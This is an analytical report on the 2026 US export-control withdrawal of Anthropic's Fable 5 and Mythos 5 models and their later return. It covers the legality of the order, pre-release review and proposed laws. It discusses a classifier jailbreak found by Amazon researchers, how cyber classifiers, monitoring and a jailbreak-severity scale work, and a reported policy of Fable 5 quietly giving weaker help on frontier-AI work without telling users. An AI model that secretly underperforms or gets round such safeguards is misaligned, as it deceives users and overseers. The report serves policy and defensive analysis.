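Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and had disabled both models worldwide by midnight. HSF Kramer says Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, though people close to Anthropic said the 90 minutes started with the earlier phone call. The deadline probably mattered little once Anthropic had the letter, because the licence requirement applied immediately and the company risked a penalty each time a model answered a foreign user.

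Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign persons. The R Street Institute points out that people register with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality, and can hide their location with a virtual private network. Blocking every connection from abroad would not have satisfied the order, because it also covered foreign persons inside the United States.

R Street calls compliance "completely impossible". That seems right if the company had only one Friday evening to comply, but too strong in general. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer describes as an apparent attempt to comply. With a few weeks' notice, the company might have kept the models running for verified Americans. Those users would have given up some privacy, and they could still have forwarded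 answers to someone abroad.

The same problem was harder for business customers, because a company may build a model into its sales software, coding tools or automated agents, where a foreign employee can use it without logging in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to identify all of these access routes, including any software that automatically switches to the newest model. Anthropic kept its other models online, so most customers could switch to Opus 4.8.

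By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Vetted defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, including Americans, whom Lutnick's requirement did not target. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that this loss set back the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

The controls also shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) noted that controls reaching foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that such a ban locks out most engineers at American AI companies, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading ones are foreign-born. This is an overestimate, because many foreign-born engineers are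 citizens or permanent residents and so are not foreign persons.

On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic's foreign staff and selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

### Whether an answer from a hosted model is an export

Someone in Paris who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back. The weights do not move, and the user never sees them. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, separated three things that Commerce might be trying to control:

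| Object of control | People affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who obtains a copy | Ordinary users of a hosted model never receive them |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain such answers | Commerce has to connect the answers to items it already controls |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Using a model may not count as a "release" of it |

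The letter named the two models but did not mention particular answers. Commerce could therefore cover ordinary users only under the broadest reading, which is also the hardest to defend.

The regulations define a deemed export as a release of technology or source code, and BIS has interpreted "release" narrowly in the past. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software or computing power remotely is not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this applied as long as the foreign user could not download the software or otherwise receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. A user of Fable 5 gets none of those things, unless an answer counts as controlled technology. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release. The Harvard Law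 Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the model.

The House has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS needs new authority, but the evidence is modest because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

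The opposing case is reasonable. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer sets out the government's likely view that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. It would be odd if a company needed a licence to email a foreign customer a controlled technical manual but could freely provide a model that wrote an equivalent one on request.

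The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will rely on the risk of distillation, in which a foreign model gains some of the original's ability by training on its answers. Anthropic has complained about Chinese companies doing this. But the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, an ordinary conversation with a model should not count as a controlled release just because the answers could be used for distillation.

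The comparison is imperfect because the government is worried about the model's skill, and distillation can copy much of that skill without recovering any of the weights. But distillation takes a very large number of answers, so the risk of it would be a better reason to limit heavy automated use than to block a single question from a nurse in Toronto.

Commerce would probably have had more success arguing about dangerous answers, because a model plainly releases its answers to the user. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that help with cyberattacks. However, Lutnick did not say which controlled items the models would help anyone make or use. An answer that nobody has requested yet is also only potential access. Under this argument, a ban on all foreign use would make sense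 only if Anthropic's classifiers could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so the legal question again depends on the disputed bypass.

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, attribute the problem to the design of the rules. Export law assumes that a known sender passes specific information to a known recipient, but a hosted model produces new text for huge numbers of people who may be anonymous. No exporter could apply for a licence for each reply.

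Besides disputing the meaning of "release", Anthropic could have argued that the regulations exempt software that its maker has distributed widely. The Harvard essay describes this defence as plausible, but it is hard to combine with the first one, because if users never receive the software, it is hard to say that Anthropic distributed it to them. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but its sanctions powers would not have been a safer basis for the order. They come from a different statute, which bars controls on "informational materials", and a court might well put a model's answers in that category.

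The text of the rules and BIS's past opinions support Anthropic's position better than Commerce's. A court that agreed might have struck down only part of the letter. Commerce could probably still have required a licence before Anthropic sent the weights abroad or gave them to a foreign employee, but it would have lacked authority to stop foreign nationals in the United States from using the hosted models.

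### The lawsuit and the November rule

No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had staff in Canada, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Its main claim was that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored international access, its law firm, Spencer Fane, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

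Anthropic negotiated over the order instead of suing, and had its models back in less than three weeks, which a lawsuit might not have achieved. HSF Kramer recommends that other companies consider negotiating too. This is sensible advice for any one company, but if every developer follows it, the government can keep using a doubtful power without a judge examining it.

The courts might also have upheld the order. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned against assuming that they would reject it, because judges defer a good deal to the executive on national security. It cited the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which some lawyers had wrongly expected to fail at the first hearing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld that designation in September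 by two votes to one, although a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule on remote access in November, but it deals with chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

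The rule's drafting largely avoids the problem in the Fable letter. BIS attached the new requirement to the supply of the chips and to changes in how a data centre uses them, so it did not have to declare remote computing an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. The rule's summary lists no control on the use of hosted models.

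BIS also used the rule to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this removed 4E091, the classification for model weights. If Commerce wanted to restrict another hosted model now, it would have much the same legal tools as in June, and it would still be unclear what counts as a release.

### Speed, secrecy and unequal treatment

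The best argument for using a letter is speed, since drafting a public rule would have taken far longer. Loveless argues that if officials believe foreigners can unlock a model's cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This suits a hosted model better than most products, because the developer can switch it back on if Commerce lifts a mistaken order, while nobody can take back working attack code from a hostile intelligence service.

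The mistake, if it was one, left most defenders who relied on the two models without them for at least two weeks. The order was also poorly targeted. It cut off American businesses and allied governments that nobody had accused of wrongdoing, but did not affect a hostile group using a different model.

The risk that publishing the details of a working bypass would help attackers justifies some secrecy, but not sending a confidential letter with no explanation to the company that had to fix the problem, or keeping the facts from Congress. The four House members offered to discuss those facts in a classified meeting.

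The lack of criteria is harder to excuse. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models, lasting up to 30 days. The order explicitly created no mandatory licensing. R Street calls the Fable letter the compulsory system that the president had just disclaimed. Kahn (2026), *Fortune*'s AI editor, similarly argued that the United States now had a licensing regime for leading models but did not want to admit it. The two documents don't conflict, because a voluntary programme leaves Commerce's older powers in place. But HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, and still had to withdraw it three days after launch. Other developers could not tell from this what they would need to do differently.

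A letter to one company also does not restrict its competitors. The Cato Institute and R Street both objected to this, and Rozenshtein wrote in June that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. The government later asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 but did not impose a licence requirement.

The difference may have an innocent explanation, since officials had a report about one bypass of one especially capable model, and "is informed" letters exist to deal with particular cases. But Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made that explanation harder to believe by publicly celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Commerce could have answered the suspicion by publishing a comparison of Fable 5 with its rivals, which House members had requested.

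Anthropic does not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay calling for authority to block models that outside testing showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. On 12 June, the company complained that the order did not follow a transparent process set out in law.

Kahn reported that the order caused panic in Europe about dependence on American AI and delight among Chinese developers of open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the order as the market's response. Z.ai advertised that anyone could download the model and run it on their own hardware. Z.ai cannot have built the model overnight, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising. The shift towards Chinese models was also well under way before June. But the order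 gave foreign governments a concrete reason to keep a model that Washington could not switch off. Washington also cannot correct or monitor a Chinese model that has been downloaded.

Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach within existing law. BIS could decide which technical measures of a model cause concern and publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items that have no classification yet. Developers would then know the rule in advance, and it would apply to all of them. BIS would have to keep revising the control as models improved, and would still need to show that using a hosted model is an export. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to write the standards and the procedure itself if the government wants to keep blocking and restoring access to models.

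## The staged return of the withdrawn models and review before release

Commerce let Anthropic's two models return in stages between 26 June and 1 July 2026. It first allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 was still offline for everyone. This made some sense, because the government could control who used Mythos 5, whereas opening Fable 5 to the public meant relying on the kind of safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed.

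### From selected partners to the public

| Date | Model | Who got access | What it depended on | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Listed US organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff | Commerce's finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place | Lutnick |
| 30 June | Both | Nobody needed a licence any longer | A new classifier for Fable 5, which CAISI tested | Lutnick |
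| 1 July | Fable 5 | Users worldwide on Anthropic's own services | No further government step | Anthropic |
| Later, no date given | Fable 5 | Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms | Restoring the connections to those platforms | Anthropic and the cloud companies |
| Later, no date given | Mythos 5 | More Glasswing partners, American and foreign | Coordination with the government | Anthropic and the government |

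Lutnick approved the first stage in a letter to Anthropic, and Reddie (2026) quotes its main terms in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce dropped the licence requirement for the organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Those organisations therefore didn't have to sort their staff by nationality, one of the hardest parts of complying with the original order. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5.

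Anthropic described the recipients as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. All of them were American, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House.

Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. He wrote on X that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Johnson, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). The word "approve" is striking because President Trump had signed an order four weeks earlier that disclaimed any requirement for government approval of new models.

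Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day on its website, its coding and office tools, and its service for software developers. Most paying subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and had to buy credits after that. Anthropic promised to bring it back to the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible".

The government kept some influence over Mythos 5 after it lifted the controls. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to add partners, but said it was still coordinating with officials on which to add. The European Union had been offered access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Chatham House could only presume that the EU would get it back. UK AISI was running tests on Mythos 5 by late July, so at least one foreign government body had access within a month.

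### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic published four commitments when it announced the return:

- It will give government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. Officials can test both before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
- When someone finds a significant bypass or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share any new safeguard for independent testing. It will also show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them.
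- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, so early access was not new. The company describes the list as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. It does not say whether Commerce demanded any of it in return for lifting the controls.

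The promise to report bypasses addresses the June dispute most directly, because the White House had heard about the Fable 5 bypass from Amazon's chief executive. However, the promise covers only "significant" bypasses, and Anthropic considered that one minor. If the company judges the next bypass the same way, it could keep its promise and officials might still hear about it from somebody else. The commitments also don't specify deadlines, an amount of computing power or a penalty for breaking them.

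### The executive order of 2 June

The government was expanding its testing before the Fable dispute. In May, Commerce announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Trump then signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) a week before Fable 5 came out.

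Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides based on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

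The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. The public could therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days. Defenders outside the government could wait up to a month to start using the model.

The period was a compromise. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the Commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted. Commerce therefore has only a supporting role in the review, though it withdrew Fable 5 ten days later.

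The tests in the order cover only cyber ability, so a model unusually dangerous in biology might not qualify. Amodei argued at the time that testing should be mandatory and also cover biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Participation is voluntary, but HSF Kramer argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out. That is probably true, though Anthropic's experience suggests that joining offers limited protection.

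### The framework that nobody outside can read

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House said they met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

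Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people whom officials or companies had briefed. The sources for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. The reviewers would come from several agencies. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

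Nolan reads the limits on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. If that reading is correct, the framework covers a risk that earlier proposals often missed: a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. But a review that begins shortly before launch would come too late to prevent most of that use.

The government has a good reason to keep the cyber tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published ones, but that reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

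### What happened to later releases

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest public example of a staged release, though it came before the framework was ready. OpenAI showed the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, released them on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and the best route to wider availability. It released the models publicly on 9 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Google also gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cyber model it announced on 21 July.

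A delay before launch is much less disruptive than a withdrawal after it. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for a model they had not yet started using, whereas Anthropic's customers went 19 days without a model they had already built into their products.

The public has little evidence of how the framework has worked since August. Outsiders can't tell which models the NSA has designated, whether any developer has gone through a full 30-day review, or whether a review has changed a release. No other model has been publicly withdrawn, which could mean that reviews are catching problems early or that nobody has brought officials another alarming report.

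At the end of September, the administration added a separate joint commitment, signed by six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies committed to independent audits and stronger internal controls, with a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

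### Whether staged access is a good idea

Staged access gives defenders a head start, as does the lag between hosted and open-weight models. Project Glasswing's results suggest that this head start can be valuable. Releasing a model to a small group first also limits the harm if the safeguards fail, and a host can trace and cut off a few known organisations more easily than millions of anonymous users.

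The value of the head start depends on its length. In two weeks, a large software company could search much of its own code, but a small hospital would probably not have installed the resulting repairs. Staged access is also a poor way to discover bypasses, because a few trusted partners have less reason to look for them than the public does. The Fable 5 bypass was found only after the public release, despite the testing beforehand.

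The choice of partners also affects who benefits from staged access. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were mostly big companies and government agencies, which already have the best security teams. The June order addresses this problem by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Staged access will mainly protect the organisations that need it least if these smaller ones continue to get access last.

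Chatham House mainly objects to excluding allied countries' defenders and safety institutes. A foreign bank may run the same programs as an American one and so have the same software flaws. Excluding foreign experts also means that fewer skilled people test the model. In Chatham House's view, this weakens both the evidence about AI risks and the trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. It adds that restrictions just before release do nothing to slow the development of more capable models. That is correct, but the June order was not meant to slow development, and a short delay can help defenders even if development continues at the same pace.

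The government could reasonably start with domestic partners, because it can check them more easily and each additional user is another possible leak. These reasons could justify a short delay for close allies, but not leaving them unsure whether they will ever get access. In August, it was still unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners under the framework.

Smaller developers told Nolan they worry that customers might prefer models that seem to have government approval, which only the largest companies can get. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by contrast, commented on a draft of the rules. But developers outside the framework don't have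 to hold back their models for a month.

Critics with very different politics object to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of R Street, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the Fable episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He considered the Biden administration's AI rules flawed but at least predictable.

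The secrecy is the easiest of these faults to correct. Officials could publish the steps of a review, the rules for choosing partners and a way to appeal, while keeping the test questions classified. Developers would then know what to expect, and outsiders could check whether the government treated competitors alike.

### Proposals for a law

Several proposals would replace the voluntary process with a statute. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led federal framework to oversee the most advanced models. Its co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that a civilian agency would be easier to question than the national security agencies. This would be a significant change from the June order, which lets the NSA director decide which models are covered.

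Anthropic's June proposal would give the government power to block dangerous models. It would also require developers to publish risk reports at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Developers would also have to hire independent evaluators. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested a system for rating them and assigning them to developers.

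Amodei expanded on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on 30 November. He proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how quickly AI can be used to improve itself, and control over the overall pace of development. He suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The government could also block training or releases.

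Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company without waiting for a law.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). He means that the leading companies would benefit from rules that their smaller competitors could not afford to follow. His most specific objection is to a bill circulating in Congress, which he says Anthropic wrote. The bill would treat a model as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Sacks estimates that the leading models are at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argues that as computing gets cheaper, the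 bill would eventually cover ordinary start-ups.

This is a fair criticism of the threshold, but a weaker one of the whole idea. Congress could raise the threshold or let an agency update it. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". The charge of capture applies at least as well to the existing framework, which large companies helped to shape and most of their competitors have never seen.

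Training compute is also an imprecise guide to danger. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, for example, share a base model but differ greatly in their ability to write attack code. A law could use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and use the test results to decide what happens next.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Developers would then have a reason to be careful without needing the government's permission to release a model. But a court can award damages only after someone has been harmed, and victims of a cyberattack might struggle to prove which model the attacker used. The damage from a large attack could also exceed what a smaller developer could pay.

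In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei's approach for nearly the opposite reason. Responding to an earlier version of the plan in September, Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. These commercial interests are a good reason for Congress to write the details itself, but they don't show that the proposals are wrong.

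None of this would by itself have settled the Fable dispute, which began with a bypass found after launch. A law that covered only the decision to release a model would leave officials with the same export controls the next time someone found a bypass after launch. Congress would also have to decide what evidence justifies withdrawing a model, how soon the developer must see that evidence, whether vetted defenders keep their access, and who hears an appeal.

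A federal law does not look close. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's November essay met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. By early December, however, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were also calling for limits.

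## New safeguards on hosted models

A developer that hosts its own model can strengthen the safeguards without retraining the model. It can train a new classifier, change how readily an existing one blocks requests, or exempt users it has vetted. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026, while negotiating the model's return.

### What the classifiers block

Fable 5's cyber classifiers sort requests by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic published the four categories in early July:

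| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
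| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Security professionals do the work in the second row every day. Whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which a classifier can't reliably determine from a conversation.

The rule on finding flaws is also hard to apply. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could find, but not those that only top experts could. This makes sense in principle, but nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until someone has found it. The limit also has to change whenever another company releases a better model.

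Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and a user who slightly outwits the classifier will usually get an answer only to one of these probably harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says that in the month before launch it also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

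The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block. When Opus 4.8 takes over a blocked cyber request in Anthropic's apps, it keeps answering until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The hand-over disrupts an honest user less than a refusal would, and an attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 would have provided anyway. The exception is attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, which no other model answers.

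At launch, Fable 5 was to give less effective help in one category, building frontier AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this policy only in its system card, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, described a "huge outcry" over it. Anthropic apologised and made these hand-overs visible too. Secret limits are a bad way to run a safeguard because users can't distinguish them from the model's ordinary mistakes and have no reason to report a false alarm.

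### The retrained classifier

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure covers only one bypass technique, which Anthropic had studied and trained the classifier to recognise. A technique the company has never seen might work much more often, and nobody can measure the classifier's success rate against all bypasses without knowing which ones people will invent.

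CAISI's favourable opinion of the safeguards is some reassurance, but the public has it only through Anthropic, without the test results behind it.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It doesn't give a rate, but an invented example shows how even a low rate can affect many people. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

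| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | 19,998 |
| Let through | 1 | 979,902 |

The classifier blocks 99 harmful requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, so about one in 200 blocked requests is harmful.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms, which is one reason Fable 5's cyber safeguard has two steps. If a slower, more careful model cleared 90% of the false alarms in this example and kept 99% of the correct ones, the system would still block 98 harmful requests but only about 2,000 harmless ones.

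Raising the first classifier's catch rate from 99% to 99.9% would stop about one more harmful request, while reducing its false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% would prevent about 10,000 false alarms. Which improvement is more valuable depends on how much damage the one missed request could do. Anthropic accepted many false alarms because it thought a single harmful request that got through could be very damaging.

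### Monitoring, stored conversations and outside reports

Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so that it can investigate and stop bypasses of its classifiers. When someone reports a new bypass, staff can search the stored traffic for other people who used it, close their accounts, and train a classifier on real examples.

Anthropic acknowledges that the policy causes real problems with customers. A law firm or hospital might be unable to use the model if it has promised that no outside company will keep its records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raised a further concern for companies, that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become "adjacent concepts". A government can ask for data that a company keeps for its own investigations.

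In September, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). This should address much of the privacy objection, but investigators will probably have less to examine if they discover a bypass weeks after someone first used it.

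Anthropic also wants outsiders to report bypasses before criminals find them. It opened a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive, and often pay for, reports of security flaws. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that such programmes are still inadequate across the industry. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report a bypass, and that developers dispute the severity of findings and set their own deadlines for fixing them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds and reports bypasses, so he has experience of the problem and an interest in the outcome. The Fable dispute fits the complaint about severity, since Anthropic called a bypass minor while the government considered it a national security problem.

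### A severity scale for bypasses

Anthropic has proposed a common scale to settle such disagreements, drafted with partners in Project Glasswing. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a bypass on four criteria and add up the scores. There is one exception. If the bypass gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. These are the criteria applied to the Fable 5 bypass, using only public facts:

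| Criterion | What it measures | The Fable 5 bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond available tools | Zero on the tasks Amazon tried, because weaker models could do them too |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws, but little is known beyond that |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little skill and effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack | Probably low, because the researchers needed several manual steps |
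| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Low if it stayed confidential, though Amazon found it within days |

The result is CJS-0, and the last three rows make no difference to it.

That score depends entirely on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. An official who thought the same technique would work on harder tasks could accept the scale, give the bypass a high score for capability gain and reach a very different result. The scale therefore wouldn't have settled the dispute in June, but it would have shown both sides which test they needed to run. Anthropic also designed the scale after the dispute, when it knew how its case would score.

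The total sets a minimum rating. Assessors might raise it if a bypass exposed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if no quick repair was possible, or if the bypass could be combined with others. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that disabled a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack would be CJS-4, and a simple database attack found in common tutorials would be CJS-0.

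Ratings also change as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious. Today the same bypass would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw.

UK AISI found in December that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges. Even a bypass that unlocked all of Fable 5's abilities on similar tasks might get a low score for capability gain, because an attacker could download a comparable model instead. The score is a reasonable measure of what the bypass adds, but it doesn't measure how much harm people could do with the two models, which might worry officials more.

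The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades to rate software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses what AI developers can learn from that history. One lesson is that a severity score doesn't measure how likely an attack is, so many teams combine CVSS with a separate estimate of likelihood.

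By November the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style system of its own. It grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). An industry-wide system would be more credible than one from a single company, but this one is still a proposal, and the companies behind it would be grading failures of their own products.

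### Later changes at Anthropic

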